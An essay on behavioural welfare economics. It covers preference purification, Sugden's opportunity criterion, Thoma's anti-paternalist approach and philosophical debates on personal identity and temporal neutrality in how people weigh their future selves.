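Hausman replied that preference purification doesn't require an inner rational agent. He describes someone who generally cares about his health and appearance, and who deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough to show that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. An economist can then conclude that he would be better off choosing fruit over sweets, without assuming that a hidden agent has weighed everything up. Hausman's critics responded in a note, *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden 2016). ("Econ" is Sunstein and Thaler's name for the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.)

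Infante and colleagues use "the inner rational agent" to mean only the capacity for consistent judgement that purification assumes. They clarify that they don't accuse anyone of believing in a little person inside the head.

They then suppose that Joe cares about his health and appearance but also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can stick too slavishly to their resolutions. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry, he regrets the cake. But if he had arrived at the cafeteria without enough money for the cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. His accounts of what matters most to him are sincere in both places, but they differ. We could ask him which one reflects his true self, but his answer might also depend on where we asked.

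This is a good answer to an argument from regret alone, because regret is also a judgement made in a particular context. It works less well if Joe says, while eating the cake, that he would rather have had the fruit. His judgement is then the same at the counter and at the mirror, and only his behaviour departs from it. An economist could rely on that judgement without assuming any hidden capacity. Hausman's approach is therefore most convincing when we know what the person thinks when choosing as well as afterwards.

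Hausman also suggests discovering people's preferences through experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that it is unclear what an unbiased experiment would be. An experimenter can ask people to choose between two options, or ask how much money each is worth to them. For some pairs, people systematically favour one option when they choose and the other when they name a price, and neither method is obviously biased.

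Hausman's own theory makes it difficult for him to treat every context-dependent choice as a mistake. He defines a preference as a person's overall judgement of which option is better, taking into account everything she considers relevant. He accepts that sound reasoning need not produce such a judgement for every pair of options. As Infante and colleagues point out, SuperReasoner could therefore find that he can't rank cake and fruit.

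### Consistency without a hidden agent

Another way to defend purification is to drop the claim that consistent preferences already exist inside the person. Philosophers call someone structurally rational if her beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however she formed them. If she intends to stay healthy and believes this requires choosing fruit, but intends to choose cake, her attitudes conflict. The philosopher Lukas Beck appeals to structural rationality in this debate. On such an account, her purified preferences are the ones she would have if she removed the conflict while changing as little else as possible. This account involves no claim about how her mind works, so it doesn't require an inner rational agent.

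But she could remove the conflict by giving up either the cake or her intention to stay healthy. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) argues that this problem is general. Thoma grants that rationality requires consistent preferences, but denies that there must be one particular consistent set that a person ought to have.

Thoma's example is a choice between two equally expensive flats. One is small and tasteful, with a short commute, and the other is large and tacky but close to nature. Someone might prefer the first after an annoying journey to work and the second after seeing pictures of the countryside at the estate agent's. This person has a reason to settle on one of them, because an agent who charged a fee for each change of mind could keep taking their money. But settling on either flat would end the fees. Thoma argues that until the person settles, there may be no fact about which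 flat is better for them. Even if their preferences ought to be precise, it doesn't follow that an economist can measure their welfare precisely.

The choice between A and B has the same structure. The person might pay a small fee in period 1 to exchange A for B, and another in period 2 to change back. She would avoid both fees if she discounted exponentially with a δ of 1, which always ranks B first, or with a δ of 0.6, which always ranks A first. She could also avoid them without any consistent ranking because, as Infante and colleagues note, nobody can exploit a person in this way if she refuses every exchange.

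Beck, as Thoma reports, answers by bringing in other reasons for choosing between the consistent rankings. For example, an economist might favour the ranking that puts fruit first because good health usually makes people's lives go better. Thoma accepts that such reasons may be good, but points out that an economist who uses them no longer relies only on the person's own attitudes. She thinks this already happens in discussions of nudging, where writers tend to presume that consumers really prefer the healthier option. In her view, economists who add their own values should do so openly and under democratic control.

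### How far a choice-based method escapes

P* doesn't rely on hidden true preferences, but critics disagree about whether this exempts Bernheim and Rangel's method from the inner rational agent critique. Infante and colleagues describe the method as similar to preference purification, while Thoma thinks it avoids the fallacy because it can leave options unranked.

If all choices count, Thoma is right. For someone whose two valuations of the mug match the medians in the experiment, P* ranks the mug above any sum under $3.12 and below any sum over $7.12. It doesn't rank the mug against sums in between, so it doesn't require either valuation to be the true one.

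The objection becomes more serious when the economist discards choices. Bernheim's test of characterization failure still doesn't require the economist to know what the person really prefers. But as Infante and colleagues describe the method, Bernheim and Rangel would also treat a choice as suspect if something impairs the person's ability to do what she wants. To apply that test to someone who takes the cake, the economist needs to know that she wanted something else. If she said so at the time, he has evidence. Otherwise he has to assume a preference that she has not shown in this choice, which is what the critics object to.

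### Four axioms that conflict

Lecouteux and Ivan Mitrouchev have tried to state the underlying problem formally, beginning with Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*. The fullest statement is in Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*. Their "contexts" are much the same as ancillary conditions, and they set out four axioms:

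- **Normative individualism:** x can be better for a person than y only if she chooses x over y in at least one context. If she chooses x over y in every context, x must be better.
- **Choice context-independence:** she makes the same choices in every context.
- **Normative context-independence:** the ranking of what is better for her is the same in every context.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** in every context, what she chooses is what is better for her there.

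The first two axioms imply the other two. Suppose tea were better for Anna in one context and coffee in another. By normative individualism, she would have to choose tea over coffee in some context and coffee over tea in another. Choice context-independence rules this out, so her welfare ranking must be the same in every context and match her choices.

When a person's choices vary, consumer sovereignty conflicts with normative context-independence. In the example of A and B, consumer sovereignty implies that B is better for her in period 1 and A is better in period 2, but normative context-independence implies that the ranking can't change between periods. Normative individualism doesn't resolve the conflict, because she chooses each option in one of the periods.

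The table shows which axioms each approach keeps, according to Lecouteux and Mitrouchev. Harrison and Ross estimate people's attitudes to risk from simple laboratory choices and use the estimates to judge decisions such as buying insurance. Sugden values people's opportunities to choose rather than the satisfaction of their preferences, and Kahneman measures how good or bad experiences feel.

| Approach | Normative individualism | Choice context-independence | Normative context-independence | Consumer sovereignty |
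|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | Keeps | Keeps, for a restricted set of choices | Keeps | Keeps, for the same set |
| Sunstein and Thaler | Keeps | Gives up | Keeps | Gives up |
| Harrison and Ross | Keeps | Gives up | Keeps | Gives up |
| Sugden | Keeps | Gives up | Gives up | Keeps |
| Kahneman | Gives up | Gives up | Keeps | Gives up |

The first row doesn't quite fit P*, which can count conflicting choices and leave the options unranked. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev assume for convenience that the welfare ranking covers every pair of options, an assumption P* drops. If an economist looks only at choices between two options, P* satisfies normative individualism and gives the same ranking in every context. It violates consumer sovereignty, but only because it does not endorse both of two conflicting choices.

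*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* (2022) is subtitled "an impossibility result", but it concludes only that a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones "might be impossible". The 2023 paper compares the problem to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, with contexts in place of voters. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet four conditions at once: it always produces a complete and consistent ranking, it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options using only the voters' rankings of those two, and it doesn't let one voter decide everything.

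Always following a person's advance choices would break the last condition, because her choices in one context would settle every case. That condition is compelling for voters because each has interests of her own, but less so for contexts, which have none. Relying on the choices a person makes in one context is not unfair to anyone if she judges better there, as the American visitor to Britain does when he is watching the traffic.

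## Valuing opportunity instead of preference satisfaction

The economist Robert Sugden, a co-author of the inner rational agent critique, thinks economists should stop trying to work out whether A or B is better for a person whose choices conflict. He thinks they should instead ask whether she can get what she wants and is willing to pay for at the time, regardless of what she wanted before. He proposed this standard for consumers with inconsistent preferences in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) and later built a defence of markets on it in his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018).

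A person's opportunity set contains all the options she can choose from. *Preferences versus opportunities* (Fumagalli, 2022) quotes a definition from the book, by which one set offers more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other and something else she might conceivably want. Sugden holds that more opportunity is always in her interest, whatever her actual preferences.

The table applies this to A and B in period 2, when the present-biased person takes A if she can, even though she had planned to take B.

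| Open to her in period 2 | What she takes | Long-run criterion | Opportunity criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 10 | Best |
| Only A | A | 10 | Worse than having both |
| Only B | B | 15 | Worse than having both |

Under the long-run criterion, an employer who removes A makes her 5 units better off. Under the opportunity criterion, removing A makes her worse off, and so does removing B, even though she wouldn't have taken B. The opportunity criterion doesn't rank having only A against having only B, because neither set contains the other.

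### The responsible agent

In period 1, the chance to take A later looks more like a threat than an opportunity, because she expects to use it to break her plan. Sugden can still count it as an opportunity for her by appealing to an ideal he calls the responsible agent, who identifies with all her actions, past, present and future. She regards the preferences she will act on later as her own, even if she can't predict them or would rather have different ones. If she expects to take A in period 2, she treats that as her own decision to make when the time comes, not as interference by another self.

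The economist Christian Schubert objected that this amounts to a person endorsing her future preferences unconditionally. Sugden replied in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) that she merely delegates future decisions to herself. When the time comes, she may follow a whim or think hard about her reasons, and in the meantime she can try to cultivate better preferences. But he conceded that he had perhaps been wrong to present the ideal so uncritically and to tie it to a criterion he recommends to everyone.

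Fumagalli doubts that most people are responsible in this sense, and asks why economists should favour the self who acts over the self who plans. The example supports his worry. Sugden doesn't claim that A is better than B, but if both options stay open until period 2, the person in the example always ends up with A, even though her earlier self wanted B. Declining to pick a self therefore has much the same practical effect as favouring the self who chooses last.

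### What a competitive market provides

Economists usually defend competitive markets by showing that they satisfy consistent preferences efficiently. Sugden wanted a defence that would hold even if people's preferences were inconsistent. In his 2004 model, rational traders compete to profit from irrational consumers, and in equilibrium the economy still satisfies the opportunity criterion. Some traders may charge a consumer each time she changes her mind, but Sugden regards such trades as benign overall when traders compete.

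Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* (2021) summarises a stronger result from the book about what groups of people can achieve by trading. For any exchange that the members of any group could arrange using only what they own, the result requires that each member could already get her part at market prices, or that at least one of them could get something clearly better.

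Suppose Anna owns coffee, Ben owns tea, and a bag of coffee costs the same as a bag of tea. If they swap one bag for one bag, each could have made the same trade on the market. If Anna gives Ben two bags of coffee for one of tea, she could have bought the tea for one bag and kept the other. In every competitive equilibrium, any exchange within a group is either one that each member could already have made on the market or one that leaves some member with less than she could have had there. This is because the exchange can't raise the total market value of what the members own, so if one ends up with more than she could afford, another must end up with less than he could afford.

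This reasoning doesn't rely on what Anna and Ben prefer, so it applies however inconsistent their preferences are. But it shows only that the market lets them make any possible trade, not that either of them is better off with what they buy. It also takes their starting possessions as given. Fumagalli objects that if those possessions reflect past injustice, using them as the baseline will tend to perpetuate it.

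### What opportunity is for

If opportunities matter for some reason other than making people better off, it is unclear what that reason is. Fumagalli points out that people who know their preferences are unstable don't always value the chance to act on them. Extra options can also do harm by making choosing more tiring or exposing someone to an addictive product. When two people depend on each other, giving each the option to cheat can leave both worse off than if they could only cooperate.

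Sugden accepts that his case for larger opportunity sets may not hold when people's choices interact in this way. He is more sceptical that choosing is a burden. Schubert cited an experiment in which shoppers were less likely to buy jam after seeing 24 varieties than after seeing six. Sugden replies that later research has not replicated the result, and that Amazon and Walmart have thrived by offering enormous ranges of products.

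Sugden answers the general question as a contractarian, which here means that he advises citizens who are considering what arrangements they could each agree to, rather than an official who wants to maximise everyone's welfare. He compares his advice to that of a financial adviser helping a thirty-year-old choose a pension. A larger pension is in her interest, other things being equal, and neither of them needs to know whether she will spend it on a cruise, on care or on a home for stray dogs. In this sense Sugden considers opportunity "prior to welfare", since it gives her the options she will use to pursue whatever matters to her.

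This argument explains why an adviser can recommend more opportunity without a theory of the good life. The argument is less convincing for someone who distrusts her later choices. She might reasonably prefer a modest monthly income for life to a larger lump sum at 65, because she expects she would spend the lump sum by 70.

In *Taking psychology seriously*, Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025) consider Sugden's criterion a step in the right direction, but argue that opportunity isn't enough because people also need the capabilities to act as agents. Sugden had already answered a related criticism by Dold and Mario Rizzo. He agreed that a sense of competence and control contributes to well-being but treated it, like health, as something a person can use her opportunities to pursue. For example, she might take a lower-paid job because it is more challenging.

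Most policies add some opportunities and remove others, which makes them hard to compare. If a café replaces coffee with hot chocolate, neither menu offers everything on the other. Counting the drinks doesn't help much, since five nearly identical teas may add less opportunity than one coffee. Fumagalli argues that it is hard to judge how different two options are without information about people's preferences, but Sugden wants to avoid using that information.

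In *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage* (2010), Sugden responds with a conception of opportunity that doesn't require anyone to list the options. In 2021 he sketched a way to compare economies by the trades that groups can achieve. If two separate economies start trading with each other, groups can achieve more trades, even if price changes mean that some individuals can afford less. This extension helps with questions about trade barriers, but not with the decision of an employer who can offer only A or only B.

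### People who want fewer options

Sugden's criterion is weakest when a person wants to restrict her own choices. Suppose that in period 1 someone offers to lock in B. The sophisticated person knows that she would otherwise take A, so she values the lock for replacing an outcome worth 6 to her with one worth 9.

The lock gives her one more choice in period 1, but that choice is whether to have fewer options in period 2. In his formal analysis, Sugden assigns zero value to an opportunity to restrict later opportunities. Offering her the lock is therefore not a gain, and using it leaves her with less opportunity in period 2.

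Markets may not give her an effective lock either. In period 1 she would sacrifice up to 3 units of immediate utility for it. By period 2 she values A at 10 and B at 9, so she would sacrifice up to 1 unit to escape. A competitive market will tend to supply both the lock and the means of escape. She will buy an escape if it means sacrificing less than 1 unit, and if she foresees this, she won't buy the lock. Sugden accepts that some commitment devices therefore work only if the law prohibits certain voluntary transactions. He thinks the important question is whether public policy should restrict a person's options at one date because she wanted the restriction earlier.

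A responsible agent in his sense wouldn't want the lock, but he grants that wanting one isn't always irresponsible in the ordinary sense, such as when someone fears an impulse to take an addictive drug. He also accepts that a contractarian must take such wishes into account, worthy or not, and that his criterion may need amending for these cases. But in 2015 he called such cases "exceptional" and thought that inconsistent people with no wish for constraint were much more common.

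By 2021 Sugden was less confident. He adapted Dold and Rizzo's example of a hypermarket opening in a small German town, imagining residents who fear its effect on their tastes and wish they could stay away, but can't resist the low prices and wide choice. He conceded that in his book he had offered little about such people beyond "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common acknowledged self-control problems are.

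The evidence suggests that these problems are common, but people don't always mind giving in. *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* (Grubiak, Isoni et al., 2021) reviews a study by Delaney and Lades in which 142 people reconstructed the previous day and reported the desires they had felt. On average, they felt about ten desires that conflicted with a personal goal, tried to resist five or six, and gave in to two of those. They didn't try to resist the other 44%. An economist who counted every broken resolution as a failure of self-control would therefore considerably overstate how common such failures are.

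Grubiak, Sugden and colleagues then asked 240 UK residents how well they recognised themselves in 32 statements about health and enjoyment. Half of the statements favoured self-control, such as "I wish I took more exercise", and half favoured spontaneity, such as "I wish I felt less bad about lazing around". People endorsed the two kinds about equally often and equally strongly. Most thought it important to make long-term plans and stick to them, but also saw no harm in occasionally taking small enjoyments instead.

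The sample wasn't representative, and the survey wasn't designed to measure whether people wanted to restrict their future choices. Someone may value spontaneity in general and still want to keep cigarettes out of the house. People's responses to offers of commitment devices are better evidence of whether they want such restrictions.

Sugden's test for protective policies makes the problem harder. He thinks a contractarian can support a policy that corrects people's errors only if those people admit to the errors. Most consumers would admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could approve of a regulator that makes firms highlight the most important clauses. Sunstein defends fuel-economy rules for cars on the grounds that buyers pay too little attention to running costs, but Sugden replies that this argument requires the buyers to agree that they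 do.

In period 1, the sophisticated person comes close to passing this test, since she expects to take A and wants someone to stop her. In period 2, she sees nothing to correct. Whether she accepts that she needs help depends on when someone asks, so applying the test still requires choosing between her selves.

### Thoma's way of avoiding paternalism

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) accepts that economists can't assume a complete set of hidden preferences, but argues that they can still rank outcomes. Thoma treats a preference as an overall judgement that a person forms, often on the spot, from more basic desires about features of her options. For example, Anna might want a drink that is warm, cheap and stimulating. One drink is better for her than another if it satisfies those desires better overall, whether or not she has ever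 compared the two.

This gives P* a new justification. If Anna never chooses hot water when tea is available, her desires presumably favour tea. If her choices between tea and coffee conflict and neither choice rests on a mistake, her desires may be too imprecise to settle which is better. Likewise, A and B are unranked because her desires don't determine how much an earlier benefit should count against a larger one.

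Thoma's approach can therefore rank some sets of options that Sugden's can't. For example, Sugden's opportunity criterion doesn't rank a café that serves only tea above one that serves only hot water, since neither menu contains the other.

Sugden replies, much as he and his co-authors replied to Hausman, that a person's sense of what matters to her may also depend on the context. The survey by Grubiak and colleagues is a limited test of this. Before rating the statements, half the participants described a meal they had enjoyed and half described an effort to improve their health. In a pilot, these memories had affected ratings for two of the four groups of statements. They made little difference in the main survey, which counts mildly against Sugden's reply, although remembering a good meal is a weaker influence than having a cake within reach.

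Thoma also acknowledges that this approach permits mild paternalism, because an economist may overrule a person who has chosen the wrong means to her own ends. Those who respect people's autonomy by deferring even to their mistaken judgements about what is good for them may wonder why they should not also defer to mistaken judgements about means.

Bernheim and Sugden disagree about how far such corrections should go. In an experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, people valued investments described either by their final payout or by their rate of return. When someone who misunderstood compound interest valued two equivalent investments differently, the experimenters treated the valuation based on the payout as correct. Sugden objects that the two descriptions are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. He adds that people untrained in finance may decide what an investment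 is worth to them without first working out its cash flow.

His objection is strongest when a person forms no belief about the payout. If she does form one, it may be wrong. An investment of $100 at 7% a year grows to about $197 in ten years, but someone who ignores compounding will expect $170. Correcting her expectation leaves her free to decide how much she cares about money in ten years.

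## Personal identity and the claims of future selves

An investor who understands compound interest may still care very little about the money she will have in ten years. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. They use the term "prudential concern" for the concern that a person has, or ought to have, for her own future. On the traditional view, called temporal neutrality, she should care equally about every part of her life. If reason requires this, someone who takes A in period 2 makes a mistake even though she knows all the facts, and so does anyone who discounts the future at a constant rate merely because it is later.

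### The case for equal concern

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". Brink (2010) explains in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* that the words "as such" still allow much unequal treatment. A person can give a distant pleasure less weight because she may not live to enjoy it. She can spend more in the years when money does her the most good. She can also save the best experiences for last if she thinks a life that improves is better as a whole than one that declines. In each case, the date matters only because it affects how likely the good is or how much it adds to her life.

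Part of the δ that economists estimate from choices could be consistent with neutrality, since it includes the risk of dying. But for a thirty-year-old that risk is far below 1% a year, so it would explain little of a 5% discount.

Thomas Nagel defended neutrality between times in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He thought that if someone will have a reason next month to want money for the rent, she has a reason now to save it. In his view, someone who doesn't see this fails to recognise the present as just one time among others. Nagel then used the same reasoning against selfishness, which he saw as a failure to recognise oneself as just one person among others.

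This extension is a problem for anyone who wants to defend prudence alone. A prudent egoist thinks that only her own benefits matter, and that it doesn't matter when she gets them. Sidgwick had already noticed that if she may ask why she should give up her happiness for someone else's, she may also ask why she should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later. She could avoid the problem by caring about everyone equally, or by caring only about her present self. To remain a prudent egoist, she has to explain why it matters who gets a benefit if it doesn't matter when.

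Sidgwick also claimed that equal concern for all parts of one's life is prominent in the common notion of rationality. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, thinks Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong, because most of us have robust preferences that conflict with such concern. These preferences don't refute temporal neutrality, which concerns how people should reason, but its defenders can't simply appeal to common sense.

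### Parfit's argument from connectedness

The best-known attack on equal concern is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which starts with what makes someone the same person over time. Parfit rejects the common belief that identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact, separate from any facts about a person's body and mind. He thinks a person's survival is like a nation's. A nation survives because its people, culture and institutions continue in certain ways, and once we know about those there is nothing more to discover.

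The relations that matter most on this view are psychological. Two stages of a life are connected if direct links join them, such as a memory of an earlier experience, an intention later carried out or a lasting trait of character. They are continuous if a chain of overlapping links joins them. On Parfit's (1973) definition, a woman who remembers nothing of a particular day twenty years ago still has continuity of memory with it if on every day since then she remembered the day before. Connectedness, unlike continuity defined this way, comes in degrees.

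Parfit argues that identity isn't what matters by imagining that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two people, and neither has a better claim to be him. Yet his relation to each of them contains everything worth caring about in ordinary survival. His reason to care about a future person is therefore that person's psychological connectedness and continuity with him, whether or not that person is him.

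Parfit supposes that he will have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. He is closely connected to himself tomorrow and much less so to himself in forty years. Since connectedness is one of his reasons for caring about his future, it can't be irrational for him to care less where there will be less of it, though he doesn't claim that he must. He also considers a more extreme claim, that without the deep fact nobody has any reason for special concern about their own future, and concludes that one can reasonably accept or reject it.

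Parfit grants the obvious reply that the old man will be just as much him, but thinks this is too trivial to support equal concern. In one sense all our relatives are equally our relatives, including birds, with whom we share distant ancestors, but a cousin could hardly use this to claim the same share of an inheritance as the children.

The weakest step is the one from less connectedness to less concern. *Personal Identity and Rationality* (Parfit 1982) relied on the general principle that it isn't irrational to think a relation less important when it holds to a lesser degree, as with friendship. Two years later Parfit accepted Shelly Kagan's objection that citing this principle against someone who believes ordinary prudence is an exception to it only assumes that she is wrong. The book instead appeals directly to connectedness as a ground for concern. But a defender of neutrality can still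 say that ordinary lives always contain enough connectedness, and that above this threshold the amount makes no difference. Parfit rejects this as indefensible, though the 1982 paper allowed that some relations have thresholds.

### How much discounting connectedness can justify

Even if the argument succeeds, it gives little support to present bias. Parfit estimates that a person's links to himself in five minutes are not significantly closer than his links to himself in five days, and may be no closer than those to himself in five months or even five years. If connectedness halves over forty years at a steady rate, it falls by about 1.7% a year (an annual δ of 0.983), or about 0.005% a day. At this rate, connectedness would take more than sixteen years to fall by a quarter, which is the discount that a β of 0.75 applies to tomorrow.

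Fading connectedness doesn't explain reversals either. If it falls at a steady rate, it works like δ, which can make a person impatient but doesn't make her abandon her plans. The same holds if connectedness falls unevenly, provided the losses compound. A student who expects graduation to change her may discount everything after it, but by the same proportion from every earlier date. How she weighs two dates against each other depends only on what will happen to her between them, so it doesn't change as they approach. If the losses don't compound, she may reverse a plan over several decades, but she still won't have reason to choose fruit on Monday and chocolate the following Monday.

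Parfit distinguishes what a person may rationally choose from what is best for her. If he is right, connectedness alone does not justify the long-run criterion, which removes β and keeps δ. His example is a young man who doesn't save because he cares less about himself in old age. The young man may not be irrational, but he is "clearly acting against" his own best interests. On this view, a δ below 1 can be consistent with rational choice without making the loss any smaller. An economist who wants to measure how good the outcome is for the whole person would still need a reason to discount his poverty in old age. Ivan Mitrouchev and Valerio Buonomo have taken questions about identity into behavioural welfare economics, where it is easy to confuse whether a choice can be excused with how good its outcome is.

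### Experiments on connectedness

Psychologists have tested whether people care less about future selves they feel less connected to. An early test, Shane Frederick's *Time Preference and Personal Identity* (2003), found only a weak correlation between how similar people expected to be to their future selves and how much they discounted the future.

In 2010 Bartels and Rips found a clearer relationship by comparing different stretches of the same person's life. People discounted both money and other benefits, such as good days at work, more heavily over intervals in which they expected their connectedness to fall more. In other studies they asked people to choose for fictional characters who would go through a life-changing event. People preferred the characters to receive benefits before the change and bear burdens after it.

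These comparisons leave open which way the influence runs, since someone who neglects her future may come to feel distant from it. Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, therefore changed people's sense of connectedness as well as measuring it. In this line of research, students approaching graduation read a short text about life after college. Some read that their core identity was likely to change radically around that time, and others read that it would stay much the same. When people felt less continuity with their future selves, they more readily accepted a smaller reward sooner. They also waited less time to save money on a purchase and wanted a larger premium for receiving a gift card later.

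The effect supports the idea that people care less about a less connected self only if weaker concern causes it. A student who expects to become a different person may also doubt that she will still like the shop that issued the gift card. In that case she gives the future card less weight because she expects to enjoy it less, which temporal neutrality allows.

In *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow* (2009), Hal Hershfield and his colleagues measured how people saw their future selves by asking them to choose between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. People who chose circles with more overlap tended to have accumulated more assets. In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), Hershfield's team used virtual reality to show some participants an aged version of their own face in a mirror, while others saw their current face.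 Participants then divided an imaginary $1,000 among four uses. Those who saw their aged face put an average of $172 into retirement savings, compared with $80 among those who saw their current face.

The money was imaginary, and seeing an old face may also make old age more vivid or let participants guess what the experimenters hope to see. Even a reliable effect would show only that feelings of connectedness influence how people treat their future selves, not whether people are right to treat them that way or which group of savers chose the better amount. Connectedness could explain β only if people felt like strangers to themselves by tomorrow, and none of these experiments suggests that they do.

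### Imprudence as a wrong to someone

If a person may rationally care less about her old age, it is harder to criticise her for ruining it. Parfit thinks we should still criticise great imprudence, on moral grounds if we can't call it irrational. He describes a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that it may cause him great suffering in fifty years. The boy regards the old man he will become much as he regards his friends' elderly parents. But it would be wrong to expose one of those parents to an early and painful death for the sake of small pleasures, so it is also wrong to do this to his future self.

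A moral theory could support this judgement in two ways. It could hold that everyone has a duty to reduce suffering, whoever suffers, and that the boy's smoking increases it. Or it could hold that people have special obligations to their future selves, as they do to their children or patients. Parfit compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and can't defend themselves against what we do now.

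The argument strengthens the case for paternalism. A person who harms only herself can usually reply that she has a right to be irrational, but nobody has a general right to commit serious wrongs. Parfit concludes that we ought to prevent great imprudence, even by coercion, although he does not dismiss two familiar objections: people do better to learn from their own mistakes, and outsiders find it harder to know what is a mistake.

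The comparison with other people also limits what the argument can support. Our duty not to harm strangers is usually stronger than our duty to help them. Smoking harms the later self, but someone who spends her whole salary mostly withholds a benefit from hers. If her future self is like another person, it isn't obvious how much of today's income that person can claim. Eating a chocolate bar one afternoon also does far less than the "great harm" Parfit has in mind.

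### One life and one agent

Brink defends neutrality by asking who bears a sacrifice and who benefits from it. If Anna gives up something so that Ben can have more, she isn't compensated unless Ben does something in return. If she gives it up for her own later benefit, that benefit automatically compensates her. For Brink, this difference explains why prudence is neutral between times in a person's life but not between people.

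A critic can object that the present Anna receives nothing when the later Anna benefits. Brink answers that this shifts the question from persons to parts of persons, and that compensating parts makes little sense. A single instant of Anna doesn't last long enough to act or to receive anything. Longer stretches of her life overlap, so any moment belongs to countless stretches, and nothing determines which of them should be compensated. He thinks the present self is better understood as a representative of the whole person, much as a government represents a nation.

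This argument works well against someone who treats the self at each time as a separate claimant. It also fits the retirement saver better than the person choosing between A and B in quick succession, whose "selves" are only labels for when she made each choice. But it assumes that the whole person's interests are the ones that count, and Parfit's division case is meant to cast doubt on that assumption.

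Brink also argues directly against the discount for weaker connectedness. If it were sound, an addict would have less prudential reason to give up his addiction, since success would leave him less connected to the man who benefits. But self-improvement is a clear case of prudent action. The example counts against the discount but does not refute it, because a weaker reason to quit can still be strong enough.

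Brink also argues from the logic of identity. If Anna at 20 is the same person as Anna at 40, and Anna at 40 is the same person as Anna at 60, then Anna at 20 is the same person as Anna at 60. Connectedness doesn't carry over in this way, because she may have strong links at each step and few between 20 and 60. Brink concludes that identity must consist in continuity, which needn't weaken as the chain gets longer. This is a good account of identity, but if identity isn't what matters, someone can accept it and still base her concern for her future self on connectedness.

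The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks the debate gives too much weight to experiences and too little to action. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), she asks what makes someone a single person even at one moment. If the two halves of a brain sent the body contradictory orders, as they could in principle, they would achieve nothing. A person has only one body to act with, so she has to settle on one thing to do, and in deciding she has to regard herself as the one who chooses among her desires. This practical need unifies her, much as the need to act together requires people who share a territory to form a state.

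Careers, friendships and even daily exercise only make sense to someone who will still exist later. Korsgaard argues that an agent who identifies with such pursuits must identify with her future to be who she is now, and that the idea of a "merely present self" has no clear content. Anomaly (2008) argues in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that Kantian replies of this kind fail to separate the practical questions from the metaphysical ones.

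Even if her argument succeeds, it shows only that people must care about their future, not that they must care equally about all of it. Someone can plan her whole life while giving her seventies half the weight of her thirties. The argument also doesn't settle the choice between A and B. In period 1, both options are still in the person's future, and taking A in period 2 may be part of a plan to live more spontaneously.

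Another response is to stop looking for one relation that supports every practical concern. Shoemaker (2005), in *Personal identity and ethics*, sets out several questions that seem to depend on identity, including when we may hold someone responsible for a past action and why she has a special concern for certain future people. He has also argued that such concerns may each relate to identity differently. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, reports that Shoemaker and Eric Olson regard being the same individual over time as irrelevant to responsibility and self-concern, but Gurba disagrees with them.

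Separating the questions is useful. Someone may be less to blame for what she did forty years ago because her character has changed completely, yet still owe the money she borrowed then. Likewise, how much a young woman cares about her old age is a different question from how much she ought to care, and both differ from how good that old age will be for her. Evidence about any one of these is only indirect evidence about the others.

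### When values change for good

Temptation is temporary, so the person who takes A in period 2 would again prefer to wait if she were planning for periods 5 and 6. Someone whose values have changed doesn't return to her earlier preference in this way. Setting β to 1 can't resolve her conflict, because that corrects the weights on different periods, while her change is in u, the value she places on the outcomes themselves.

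Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. In middle age he asks for her consent. She may feel that her promise was to the young man she married, and that the man now asking can't release her from it.

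This differs from the case of a smoker who asks a friend never to give her cigarettes, even if she begs. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction impairs the smoker's judgement. The landowner is thinking clearly, so if his wife overrules him, it has to be because she owes something to his earlier self.

Brink denies that the older landowner is a different person from the young socialist. The landowner presumably shaped his own change of mind, and a person can change a great deal in this way while the stages of his life stay connected. If the two were different people, prudence would give the socialist no reason to consider the landowner at all. Nagel suspected that prudence might not apply when someone expects to hold principles that he now finds pernicious.

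In Brink's view it does apply, but what a person should do depends on how good the conflicting ideals are. If the later ones are better, she has reason to favour them, even if she can't yet see why. If both are worthless, she should look for others. If both are valuable, she should try to leave room for each. For example, a young athlete might protect her health and education for the sake of a later career. If no compromise is possible, she might toss a coin. She can also avoid many of these conflicts, because what she does now affects what she will come to value.

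This is sensible advice to the person herself, but it is much less useful to an economist who hopes to judge her welfare from her choices, because he would have to decide whether socialism is a better ideal than keeping the family estate.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) avoids ranking the ideals. He proposes that a person whose choice may change her values should evaluate the outcomes with a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. The socialist can then give his older self's values some weight without deferring to them entirely. But, as with any weighted sum of different selves' values, someone has to choose the weights and put the values on a common scale.

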